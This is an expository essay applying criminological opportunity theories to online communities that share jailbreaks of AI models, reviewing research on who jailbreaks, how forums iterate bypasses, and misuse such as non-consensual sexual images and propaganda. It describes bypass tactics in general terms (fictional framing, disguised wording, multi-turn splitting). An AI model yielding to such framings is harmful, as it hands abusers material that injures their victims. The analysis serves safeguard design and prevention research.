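# Situational crime prevention and online communities that share ways around AI safeguards

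## Safeguards, jailbreaks and opportunity theories of crime

A jailbreak, or bypass, is an input or method that gets a generative AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Many people look for jailbreaks together on forums, chat servers and websites, where they exchange bypasses, test them and compete to find new ones. Some of these bypasses reach people who want to use them to do harm. Criminologists have spent half a century studying how the immediate setting of an offence makes it easy or hard to commit, and what happens when someone changes that setting. Their work suits companies that offer AI models to the public, because such a company controls the setting in which people use its model but has very little influence over who they are or what they want.

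### Safeguards and what a jailbreak does to them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving prohibited output. Providers usually combine several. In refusal training, which happens before release, the developer gives the model many examples of requests it should decline and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it declines similar requests as well. After release, an input filter, often a second and smaller model, checks each request and blocks it if it looks forbidden. An output filter does the same to the answer before the user sees it. Account rules apply to users and include terms of use, age or identity checks, usage limits, and suspension for repeated violations. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* compares similar layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and the hope is that they do not line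 up. In 2025 three leading developers added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

Refusal training generalises from examples, so a model may answer a prohibited request that looks unlike any of them. A filter blocks only what it detects. Account rules work only if the provider can identify the user, and a banned user may return under another name. Most jailbreaks target the training and the filters, for instance by presenting a prohibited request as fiction, disguising its wording, or spreading it over many turns that each look innocent. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of prohibited requests. Researchers score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of prohibited requests that a jailbreak gets the model to answer.

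All this assumes that the provider runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, without a filter or an account. With some further training, they can also stop it from refusing requests. The model's developer can't monitor how it is used or withdraw access.

### Breach of terms, harm and crime

Discussions of AI misuse often conflate jailbreaking a model, harming someone with it and committing a crime with it. Jailbreaking a hosted model ordinarily breaches the provider's terms of use, and the provider is likely to respond with a warning or by closing the account. Harm requires a victim, such as someone who is defrauded or a pupil whose classmates share a fake nude of them. An act is a crime only if a law prohibits it, and laws differ between countries.

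Any of these can occur without the others. A user who coaxes a chatbot into writing an obscene poem has broken the terms but hurt nobody. A user who asks for a polite letter in the style of a bank and mails it to pensioners has attempted fraud without needing a jailbreak, because the request looked harmless. In many countries, producing a few kinds of output, above all sexual images of children, is a crime whatever the user does with them.

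Most jailbreaking only breaches a provider's terms. People do it out of curiosity, for sport, or to get past a refusal they think is silly, and paid testers who have the provider's permission breach nothing. The criminological terms "crime" and "offence", when applied to AI here, therefore mean harmful misuse: getting prohibited output in order to injure, defraud or exploit someone, or getting output that is criminal to make. Finding a bypass for its own sake does not count. Belonging to a jailbreak-sharing community does not make someone an "offender", although a member who publishes a working method may make it easier for someone else to commit an offence.

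A lawyer would find this definition loose, because some harmful uses break no law in some places. Criminologists who study opportunity also depart from legal definitions. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) advise analysts not to define offences in legal terms, arguing that offenders seldom think in them. A man walking down a street looking for something to steal may not have decided whether to take it from the garden, the carport or the house, though the law treats these differently.

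### Routine activity theory

In 1979 the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson tried to explain why burglary and other predatory crime had risen so much in the United States while incomes were also rising, a pattern that theories tracing crime to poverty had trouble explaining. They proposed that a predatory crime happens when a likely offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. A guardian is anyone whose presence discourages the offence. Guardians include police officers and security guards, as well as neighbours, doormen and co-workers, who mostly protect things without meaning to.

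Crime can therefore rise without any change in the number of would-be offenders or the strength of their motives, if there are more targets or fewer people around to watch them. According to Felson and Clarke, both changes happened in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. More women took full-time paid work, so more homes stood empty during the day, and those homes held more goods that transistors and plastics had made light enough to carry off. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of the annual burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year. Their explanation is plausible because empty homes and portable goods make burglary easier. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because televisions were getting lighter while burglary was climbing, and two series that both trend steadily will correlate whether or not one affects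 the other.

In their scheme, a target's suitability depends on its value, inertia, visibility and access, all judged from the offender's point of view. Inertia mostly means weight. Value depends on what the thief wants, which is why record shops lose more copies of the current hit than of a Beethoven recording at the same price.

John Eck, a criminologist at the University of Cincinnati, later extended the three elements into a double triangle. *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (Clarke, 2012) describes the inner triangle's sides as the offender, the target and the place, and the outer triangle's sides as a controller for each. Handlers, such as parents or close friends, restrain offenders. Guardians protect targets, and place managers, such as landlords or bar staff, look after places. An offence becomes likely when an offender and a target are in the same place and no controller is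 present and effective.

The analogy with a hosted AI model is simple but rough. The provider is most like a place manager, since it owns the service, sets the rules and can ban users. Its filters and monitoring partly fill the role of a guardian. Handlers are harder to find, because the people whose opinion matters most to someone who breaks safeguards for fun may be the other forum members, who may well encourage it.

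### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing the immediate setting rather than the people in it. Ronald Clarke developed the approach with colleagues at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, from the early 1970s. An early prompt was a study of young people who ran away from training schools, residential institutions for delinquents. Clarke recalls that the school's environment and regime explained running away better than the runaways' personality or background.

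Situational crime prevention takes its model of the offender from the rational choice perspective in criminology. In this view, an offender wants something and weighs the benefits of a crime against the drawbacks, hastily and with poor information. Immediate consequences count for more than distant ones, so the chance that someone will step in on the spot deters more than the prospect of a sentence next year.

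This kind of prevention has to be tailored to a specific kind of offence. Felson and Clarke point out that a joyrider looks for acceleration, a thief who sells parts may prefer an older car, and a person stranded after a night out takes whichever car is convenient. A measure that stops one of these car thieves may not stop the others. Analysts therefore often write out an offence step by step, as a crime script, and look for steps they can block.

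Clarke's 1997 catalogue listed 16 techniques. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, expanded the list to 25, with five under each of five strategies. The examples below come from a one-page chart, *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

| Strategy | Techniques | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets; control access; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons | Steering column locks on cars |
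| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | Two clerks on duty in a convenience store |
| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | Ink tags on merchandise |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Separate enclosures for rival football fans |
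| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | Litter bins |

Some of these have obvious counterparts for a model provider. A filter hardens a target, and an identity check reduces anonymity. Under "discourage imitation", the chart includes the example of censoring details of how an offender committed a crime, which comes close to the problem of shared jailbreaks.

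The column on provocations exists because of Richard Wortley, who argued in a series of papers from 1996 that Clarke's scheme covered only half of how situations lead to crime. Clarke's techniques assume that a person arrives at the scene already willing to offend. Wortley held that the scene can also create that willingness, in four ways. It can prompt people, as when a shopper sees others stealing and copies them. It can pressure them, as when friends who steal expect a newcomer to join in, or a boss tells a clerk to falsify the accounts. It can permit offending by making an excuse available, such as that everyone does it or that the shop has insurance. And it can provoke people through crowding, noise or equipment that keeps failing. In Wortley's model, these precipitators first ready the person to offend. The person then weighs the advantages and disadvantages, and opportunity determines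 whether the offence goes ahead.

Wortley also warned that obtrusive measures such as bolts, screens and bossy notices can challenge a committed offender to try harder. For people who jailbreak models as a game, beating the barrier is the appeal, so a conspicuous new safeguard might attract as much effort as it deters. This is a hypothesis drawn from theory and Wortley's work on prisons, not a finding about AI.

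Cornish and Clarke accepted most of Wortley's techniques but doubted how widely they applied. They distinguished three types of offender: predatory offenders, who arrive ready to offend; mundane offenders, who have scruples and need an excuse; and provoked offenders, who had no intention of offending until the setting prompted them. They argued that a ready offender needs only one opportunity, while pressures and provocations usually turn people into offenders only after long or repeated exposure, as in a prison. They therefore kept opportunity as the main element of their approach and treated Wortley's additions as secondary. They also cautioned that the softer measures probably work best on beginners and the ambivalent, who may not be the people committing the serious offences.

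Visiting a jailbreak-sharing forum every evening for months is much closer to prolonged exposure than a single trip to a shop is, so Wortley's pressures and permissions may matter more there than Cornish and Clarke would generally allow. But if the forum consists mainly of hobbyists, with a few predatory members, a measure could halve the membership without much reducing serious misuse.

In 2021, little was known about how well situational crime prevention works against online offending. In *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), the Dutch crime research institute NSCR looked for studies that measured a cybercrime before and after an intervention, with a comparable control group, and found only experiments with warning banners. Most of the 25 techniques had a track record against offences such as burglary and car theft but had not been rigorously tested online.

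### The objection from root causes

Many criminologists disliked the approach from the start. After the Home Office group published its first study of crime and opportunity in 1976, a reviewer compared the idea to "playing with one's toes" and predicted it would not catch on. The lasting complaint was that it ignored the root causes of crime. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter, lists social structure, genetic make-up and unhappy childhoods as the usual candidates. If these produce the urge to offend, a better lock will only divert that urge elsewhere.

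Felson and Clarke replied that opportunity has as good a claim as anything to be a root cause, because no crime can occur without the physical chance to commit it, whereas many people from broken homes never offend and many from comfortable ones do. This does not establish much, since oxygen is necessary for every fire, yet arson rates do not vary with the supply of oxygen. They needed evidence that the amount of crime varies with opportunity. Clarke later used a different argument, taken from Paul Ekblom, that opportunity is a near cause and near causes act more strongly and directly than a disposition formed many years before. He also cited the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who had warned that criminologists would become irrelevant to policy if they kept explaining crime by causes that nobody can change.

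The best-known evidence concerns suicide, which few would call a casual or opportunistic act. According to figures that Clarke reproduces, 5,298 people killed themselves in England and Wales in 1958, and 2,637 of them used domestic gas. Nearly every home had a supply of gas made from coal, which contained a lethal amount of carbon monoxide. During the 1960s, to save money, the industry changed first to gas made from oil, which was less poisonous, and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. By 1977 gas suicides had fallen to 8 and total suicides had fallen 26 percent, to 3,944, although nobody had done anything about the despair behind them. (Clarke gives 35 percent, which is the fall from the peak of 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975.)

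The same figures show that suicides by methods other than gas rose from 2,661 to 3,936 over the period. That increase equals nearly half of the fall in gas deaths. If all of it came from people switching methods, Clarke's statement that there was little displacement would be too strong. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, also found that suicide by other means had generally increased, and had increased markedly in some groups.

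The rise in suicide by other methods may have had a separate cause. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicide by other methods closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. This would mean that hard times caused the increase and that the change of gas partly hid it, although this is again a correlation between two series that may simply have been rising together. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, a note on gas suicide, came to a similar view of Scotland and the Netherlands, where removing the poison seemed to have had less effect. They concluded that other kinds of suicide happened to be rising at the time and masked the benefit. Even if every additional death by another method was a switch from gas, just over half of the reduction in gas deaths represented lives saved.

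So people who lose one way of acting on an urge do not always turn to another, even when the urge is strong. Felson and Clarke argue that people did not switch to other methods of suicide because the alternatives were worse. Gas was already in the house, and it was painless and bloodless. An overdose meant collecting enough pills and was less likely to kill, and hanging or jumping took more resolve. A person whom one AI model refuses is in a different position, because they may be able to open another model in a new browser tab.

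## How a shared method changes the opportunity for misuse

The same browser can also open a forum where somebody has already found a way past the refusal. A crime script helps show what difference this makes. *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (2020), Miró-Llinares and Moneva's review of how opportunity theories apply to the internet, cites earlier scripts of online offences, such as Hutchings and Holt's script for the market in stolen data. Nobody seems to have published one for misuse that relies on a shared jailbreak, so the script here is based on theory rather than a sample of real cases.

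### The script of a misuse event

Suppose a man wants a fake nude picture of a colleague, and an image generator has refused to make one.

| Step | What he does | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting an output | Asks for the picture and meets a refusal | Friends or family; the provider, through the message it shows him |
| Finding a community | Looks for people who have got past the refusal | Search engines; the company that hosts the forum |
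| Copying a method | Takes a bypass that a member has posted | Forum moderators; the host |
| Getting access to a model | Opens an account or uses an old one | The provider; app stores and payment firms |
| Testing and adapting | Tries the method and alters it when it fails | The provider, which can see a run of blocked requests |
| Obtaining the output | Receives the picture | The provider, with an output filter |
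| Using it | Sends it round the office | Recipients, the employer, messaging platforms, the police |
| Reporting back | Posts that the method worked, perhaps with an improvement | Moderators; the provider's staff, if they read the forum |

Real cases will be messier. A regular member already knows where to look, and someone whose first attempt fails goes back for another method. One offence may also need several outputs. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tests models over several turns with requests for each stage of a fraud or cybercrime, because a criminal project rarely involves only one question.

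The provider controls the testing, the output and access to the model. It has little control over the forum, and it can do almost nothing once the picture is going round the office. An output filter can stop the picture no matter where the man got his method.

Reporting back that a method works has no real counterpart in burglary. A burglar who finds an unlocked window has good reason to keep quiet, since the next thief will empty the house. One person's use of a jailbreak doesn't use it up for others, although publicity may lead the provider to block it. Later readers learn from the man's post that the method still works, and if the forum is public, the provider can learn this too.

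### Target, guardian and place

The "target" in this script could be either the model, which is supposed to withhold something the man wants, or the colleague. A better filter counts as target hardening if the target is the model, but it belongs under "control tools and weapons" if the target is the colleague, because the model is then a tool. For harmful misuse, it makes more sense to treat the colleague as the target, since she is the one who suffers.

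Someone trying to get a picture that a model is meant to refuse judges the model much as a thief judges goods. Inertia, the weight that makes goods hard to steal, is the hardest quality to apply here, since a model's output weighs nothing. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (Ahmad and Thurasamy, 2022) reports that some scholars have proposed file size as the online equivalent of weight, because a large file takes longer to steal. For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is the refusal. A shared jailbreak weakens that obstacle for everyone who reads the post, much as transistors made television sets lighter and easier to steal.

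The guardian is harder to identify. Criminologists who study cybercrime usually count antivirus software as a guardian, but Miró-Llinares and Moneva note that it might equally be a feature of the target, and they prefer to reserve the term for people, as the theory originally did. For AI, a workable division is to treat an automatic filter as part of the target, because it makes the output harder to get, and monitoring that can bring an account to a person's attention as guardianship, because it makes the user more likely to face consequences. Many systems combine filtering with this kind of monitoring.

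A guardian also has to understand the situation. Miró-Llinares and Moneva cite Vakhitova and Reynald's suggestion that people online will act as guardians only if they know enough about the context. The provider's staff may see a photograph and a request without knowing that the woman in the photograph works two desks away from the person making the request, and the co-workers who know this can't see the request.

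The forum and the model's service are also run by different people. Moderators can remove a post but can't see what members do with a model, while the provider can see what users do on its own service but can't remove the post. As of 2020, Miró-Llinares and Moneva had found no in-depth research on how far moderators of forums and chats deter offending.

### Yar's objection

Yar (2005) questioned whether offenders and targets online meet at a particular place and time, as routine activity theory requires. Burglars live some distance from the houses they rob, and residents leave for work at regular hours, so researchers can predict roughly where and when burglaries will cluster. On the internet, no site is farther away than any other, sites appear and vanish, and people come and go at all hours, so researchers have much less to base predictions on. Yar concluded that the theory's core concepts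 would largely carry over, but that anyone who applied the whole framework unchanged would run into problems.

Reyns, Henson and Fisher (2011), in *Being Pursued Online*, replied that a network can bring an offender and a victim together even if they are never online at the same moment. A threatening email, for example, stays in the inbox until the recipient opens it. They tested their adapted theory on 974 college students and found that online exposure to risk, proximity to offenders, guardianship, attractiveness as a target and the students' own online deviance all predicted whether they had been cyberstalked. Miró-Llinares and Moneva go further and argue that offenders and targets may meet more easily online, because a single post can go on affecting others for a long time. They treat a forum or a chat channel as a "cyber place" with its own traffic, access rules and visibility to outsiders.

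The replies work fairly well for jailbreaks. The user and the model do meet in something like the ordinary sense, since the user sends a request to a particular service at a time the provider can record. The person who found the method doesn't need to be there, because one member can post it in March and another can copy it in June.

Yar's point about distance still holds, however. An AI user can reach one provider about as easily as another, so the theory is less useful for predicting which model people will misuse.

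### Tests on victims of cybercrime

Researchers have often tested routine activity theory on cybercrime, mostly with surveys that ask people what they do online and whether they have been victims. In one of the larger tests, *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) analysed six kinds of cybercrime in a sample of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly played a part in victimisation. Results varied for accessibility and for personal guardianship, such as computer skills, while the target's value and technical guardianship, such as antivirus software, had almost no effect.

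Ahmad and Thurasamy reviewed 24 studies of hacking, malware, phishing, fraud and identity theft and found similarly mixed results. People who shopped or banked online were more often victims. Time on social networks didn't predict phishing or fraud in most of the large studies. Antivirus software was a poor predictor of safety, and in some studies the people who had it were victims more often than those who didn't. In *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization*, Huber, Pospisil and colleagues (2025) also found that more physical and personal guardianship was associated with more victimisation in a representative survey in Austria.

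The obvious explanation is that people install protection after an attack. A longitudinal study that Ahmad and Thurasamy describe partly supports this. Victims had more protection at the next survey, but it didn't reduce their risk at the one after that. A 2017 meta-analysis that started from 88 studies, *Cyber-Routine Activities Theory and Cybercrime Victimization*, was more favorable to the theory, with significant effects for both digital guardianship and online lifestyle.

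All this research concerns the habits and precautions of possible victims. A model provider, by contrast, runs the safeguard itself for all its users and can compare what they do before and after a change. The disappointing record of antivirus software and the favourable meta-analysis are therefore both weak evidence about whether a provider's filters work. *Investigating the Intersection of AI and Cybercrime* (Shetty, Choi and Park, 2024) applied the theory directly to AI-enabled crime, using social media analytics, but it looked for risks and trends and did not measure whether a provider's safeguard reduced misuse.

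### A model of the choice

The rational choice perspective suggests a simple rule for when someone will try to misuse a model:

p × b > c + q × s

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, b is the benefit if it does, c is the effort, q is the chance of detection and s is the severity of the sanction. The person tries when the left side is larger. All the numbers that follow are invented, and b, c and s are measured in hours of the person's time.

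Suppose finding a working method takes 20 hours and copying one takes 5 minutes. If 200 people each search alone, they spend 4,000 hours in total. If one person searches and the other 199 copy, they spend about 37 hours in total, an average of 11 minutes each, although the finder still spends 20 hours and everyone else spends 5 minutes.

Most of the forum's members would never have done the work of finding a method themselves, so the forum has not saved them nearly 4,000 hours. Take someone who values the output at 3 hours of work and has an 80 percent chance of getting it, so that p × b is 2.4 hours. Suppose they also have a 5 percent chance of losing an account that would take 10 hours to replace, which makes q × s half an hour. With that risk included, searching alone comes to 20.5 hours, far more than 2.4, so they don't try. Copying comes to a little under 0.6 hours, so they make an attempt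 that they would not have made without the forum.

On the same numbers, a copier is hard to deter. The chance of success would have to fall from 80 percent to below about 19 percent, or the chance of detection would have to rise from 5 percent to about 23 percent. Doubling the search time to 40 hours would not affect the copier as long as somebody still completed the search and posted the result. Fewer methods might appear, but just as many people would use each one until it stopped working.

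Sharing may affect the other terms too. Other members have tested the method, so p is probably higher than it would be for a beginner's own attempt. Sharing could raise or lower the chance of detection. Two hundred people sending similar requests give the provider a pattern to look for, but members may also learn from each other how to avoid attention. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger.

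The model's most serious omission is the enjoyment of searching for a method. Under the model, no one with these preferences would spend 20 hours to gain something worth 3 and then give the method away, yet people do post methods. For someone who likes the puzzle, the 20 hours are part of the reward. If e is that enjoyment, the condition becomes p × b + e > c + q × s, and a harder safeguard may raise e along with c. Finders and copiers can have quite different motives, so they may respond to the same measure in opposite ways.

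In the formula, a harsher punishment can also make up for a lower chance of detection, so a 5 percent chance of losing 10 hours counts the same as a 50 percent chance of losing one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies criminological theory to AI models as the offenders, summarises deterrence research as showing that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. If this holds for people who misuse models, a severe but rare ban will deter them less than the formula implies.

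The calculation also leaves out people's scruples and the fact that few users know p or q. Finally, b should measure the benefit over the person's next best option. Someone who can get nearly the same thing elsewhere without a jailbreak has little reason to spend even five minutes on one.

### How much misuse needed a bypass

In the early days of generative AI, people who misused it usually managed well enough without getting around its safeguards. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, sorted 191 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people exploited what the tools could readily do, such as imitating a voice, inventing an online persona or producing text in bulk. The study found only two real-world attacks on AI systems themselves: a tool that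 let artists spoil their pictures for anyone who trained a model on them without permission, and an uncensored chatbot. It counted four cases of jailbreaking, all of them research demonstrations, and recorded no case of someone jailbreaking a model to hurt or defraud anybody.

That was more than two years ago, and press reports were never a good source on this point. A journalist who writes about a fake photograph of an explosion has seen the photograph but seldom the requests that produced it. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaking may happen without publicity. Mai similarly complains that incident reports on AI-enabled crime rarely specify the model or how its defences performed. Some cases that look like ordinary use may therefore have involved a bypass.

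Nobody appears to have repeated the count for later years. *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI* (Marotta and Madnick, 2025) analysed over 70 incidents from 2023 to 2025, but its purpose was to judge whether the treaty is adequate for AI-enabled threats.

The best newer evidence is in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption of the technical side of cybercrime. Most offenders who adopted AI used mainstream products, and the clearest effects were in work that was already heavily automated, such as running social media bots, gaming search engines and some romance scams. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already download other people's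 scripts. Hughes and colleagues also think that others have exaggerated the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors, since newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

Cybercriminals are still interested in bypasses. An earlier study of 160 forum threads, which Hughes and colleagues describe, found that members talked largely about jailbreaking or adopting mainstream AI tools, though they seem to have achieved much less than they discussed. The study by Hughes and colleagues also leaves out states and serious organised crime, and it appeared in March 2026, so it can't show what offenders have done with the more capable models released since.

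Making sexual images may take even fewer steps. Hughes and colleagues point to the Grok image generator, which needed no specialist adaptation when people used it in early 2026 to make sexualised and violent pictures of real people without their consent. With a tool like that, the man in the script can skip the forum. People who make sexual images of children have instead retrained models to get around the restrictions, according to a study that Hughes and colleagues cite.

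Effective safeguards would themselves make misuse with a bypass look rare, because when a refusal stops someone for good, there is no incident for a journalist or researcher to count. Its apparent rarity therefore doesn't show that safeguards hardly matter. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that safeguards were helping to keep new harms from growing. Mai ran 20,088 evaluations on fourteen models and found that safeguards significantly affected how much information useful for crime the models gave. Mai's result comes from tests and the forum evidence comes from real offenders, but both suggest that safeguards matter.

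Measures against shared methods can nevertheless prevent only the misuse that depends on a bypass. If that were one case in ten, ending sharing completely could prevent at most a tenth of cases, and fewer if some people found a method themselves. That tenth could still include some of the most serious cases, such as help with a biological weapon, because developers have worked hardest to block those requests.

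## Who looks for bypasses and how they find them

People who find bypasses and give them away mostly say they enjoy the search. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), the fullest account, is based on interviews with 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

### What early jailbreakers said

Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in public discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, and asked each of them to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. After the first interview, the researchers also began asking people to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing.

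The researchers used grounded theory, a method for studying subjects that are too little understood to start with a hypothesis. Researchers using this method attach short labels to interview passages, sort the labels into categories and build an explanation from how the categories relate. They start analysing after the first interview, so early answers shape later questions, and stop recruiting when new interviews add nothing to the categories. In this study, the first round of labelling produced 265 labels on more than 2,000 passages.

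The activity had five features: people were looking for the model's limits, meant no harm, worked by hand, built on one another's finds, and seldom knew why a trick worked. Most did it in their own time out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another described spending an hour or two in a kind of trance of trial and error. Many also worried about what the models might do and wanted to show that the safeguards were weak. Some were professionals or hoped to become one, and many liked the attention they got online.

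Recruiting through acquaintances, or snowball sampling, is a good way to find members of a small scene that has no membership list, but the resulting sample can't be used to describe malicious users. Someone who plans to defraud people has good reason not to demonstrate his methods on Twitter, so he is unlikely to be among the first people the researchers contact. Interviewees then suggest people they know, which keeps the sample within one social circle. Anyone with something to hide can also decline a recorded video call, or accept it and not mention what they are hiding. Interviewing 280 people this way instead of 28 would not have fixed these problems.

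Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants would be unlikely to disclose illegal activity. They also studied only people who share jailbreaks openly, and they define the activity, which they call "red teaming", as inherently non-malicious. The absence of malice is therefore partly a result of how they defined their subject. The interviews are good evidence that curiosity and fun are enough to keep some people jailbreaking, but they can't show what proportion of jailbreakers mean harm.

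Ordinary users have a more practical mix of motives. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in June and July 2024. All used a chatbot at least once a week and were drawn from a representative sample of UK adults. A chatbot had refused a request from 351 of them, and 231 had tried to get a refused output anyway, about half of them only once. Testing the chatbot's limits (129), entertainment (121) and looking for specific information (120) were about equally common motives, and respondents could choose more than one.

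Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to get around a refusal, however simple. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. "Looking for specific information" could cover both that writer's research and a poisoner's, and few people would volunteer a criminal purpose even in an anonymous survey. So this study can't measure malice either, but it does suggest that wanting the output is a much more common motive than the interviews with enthusiasts imply.

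### How novices and experts performed

In an experiment reported in *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 92 people tried to get GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to write a convincing fake news story. They rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or lower counted as novices and the other 46 as experts. Everyone worked alone, without seeing any examples, and could try as often as they liked. Half of each group could also ask ChatGPT for help designing a prompt. Human raters scored the model's answers from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed response).

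Experts got detailed answers more often and were more likely to find several methods that worked. Some novices failed every time, but others succeeded with no special knowledge. The two groups differed most at the start. Thirty-nine novices and 11 experts began by simply asking for the fake story, and the model refused them all. Twenty-one novices then made small changes to the request, which also failed. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), although a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

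Forty-one of the 46 experts (89 percent) imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, often down to the key phrases. (The paper gives 95.3 percent, which doesn't match these counts.) Novices sometimes arrived at similar ideas by themselves, and their prompts were more varied. Several novices used a type of pretext that Yu and colleagues had not identified in the 448 prompts they collected from forums and websites, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer.

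Experts were experts partly because they knew which prompts were already in circulation. That knowledge may have helped them succeed and also narrowed what they tried. Yu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the novices' variety, but they didn't test it, for example by showing existing prompts to some novices and not others.

The success rates are out of date. GPT-3.5 was easy to fool, and developers now work hardest to block requests far more serious than a fake news story. Hughes and colleagues report that by late 2024, users of cybercrime forums were complaining that working jailbreaks had become hard to find. The imitation is more likely to have lasted, since it reflects how people approach a problem that others have already worked on.

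### How a group finds a method

Members of jailbreak-sharing communities mostly find methods by modifying each other's prompts. A member copies a prompt that once worked, changes something, tries it and posts the result. Others comment, and some copy the new version and change it again. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed compared this to improvised comedy, in which a group keeps playing with the same idea. Many interviewees took inspiration from other people's prompts and were generally careful not to claim credit for them.

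JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, made the testing part of this cycle visible. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks as they change, people uploaded prompts, which appeared on the site after a brief check. Logged-in users then voted for the ones that worked and against the ones that didn't, and could change their votes later.

A group is more likely than one person to find a bypass because it can try more variants. Suppose, for illustration, that each new variant has a 2 percent chance of working. Someone who tries five has about a 10 percent chance of finding one that works. If 100 people try one each, the chance that at least one variant works is 87 percent, and everyone else can then copy it. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they won't be if most people start from the same few prompts, as the experts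 did. If the 100 variants amount to only ten different ideas, the chance falls to 18 percent. A community may therefore gain more from a few naive newcomers than from many more experts.

The cycle also produces many poor methods. Yu and colleagues tested the prompts they had collected, excluding any with negative votes, on three models. On average, the models answered without refusing only 20 to 29 percent of the time, depending on the type of prompt, and some of those answers contained nothing useful. Only four of the 448 prompts worked reliably enough across models and requests for Yu and colleagues to call them universal.

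It is unclear how elaborate these methods need to be. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) drew on more than two million conversations with chatbots, including some from events and websites where people went to test a model's limits. By most measures, jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chats. But Creo and colleagues classed a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, so an insult could count as a jailbreak while a politely disguised request for something dangerous might not. Their finding therefore probably applies more to rude users than to carefully made jailbreaks. The prompts that Yu and colleagues collected averaged 293 words, and the longer ones tended to work slightly better.

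### People who want to do harm

Researchers have mostly had to learn about malicious users by reading their posts. For *Say it's only fictional*, a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, Molas and Lopes (2024) monitored dozens of far-right groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit. They selected 337 messages, comments and images that were about AI or apparently made with it, all posted between late 2023 and the summer of 2024.

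These users wanted pictures, songs and videos for propaganda, and they looked for bypasses much as the hobbyists did. They asked one another which tools to use and tested ideas as a group. In one case, several accounts suggested different wordings until they got racist jokes out of a model. People banned by a provider explained what had given them away and where they went next.

They were also more secretive than the hobbyists. Some moved to private messages or told others not to post prompts in public. Some asked another member to make an image for them, which Molas and Lopes interpret as a way to avoid being flagged. They complained mainly about refusals and bans, and some worried that free tools would start charging. In one post, a member promised a way past a filter in five to ten tries.

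Molas and Lopes conclude that the providers' rules had been relatively successful in disrupting these users. The complaints show that the rules were a nuisance, but someone would have to count the groups' output before and after a change in enforcement to find out whether the rules reduced their propaganda. The 337 posts were chosen because they involved AI, so they can't show how many far-right users try to jailbreak it. Some of the behaviour in the report needed no bypass, such as using an ordinary image tool to blend a slogan into an innocent-looking picture.

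People who want fake sexual images of real people often depend on others to make them. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running series of 4chan threads between June and November 2025, along with posts on Reddit. They counted 17,702 image requests in the 4chan comments, of which only 62, or 0.4 percent, were fulfilled. The software that labelled the comments missed some cases, so the true figure is probably higher, but most people who asked seem to have received nothing.

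Some users learned to make the images themselves. Most 4chan users post anonymously, so Medeiros and colleagues could follow only the 391 who used a name, who wrote about 4 percent of the comments. Seventy-one of them started posting images after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of the 71 (56.3 percent) had already been in contact with an "educator", someone who shares guides and answers technical questions. Medeiros and colleagues say this share may be a lower bound because some users had started making images before the study began, but the true share could also be lower if those users had less contact with educators. The study also doesn't compare the 71 with named users who never made an image. If those users had talked to educators just as often, the contact may have made no difference.

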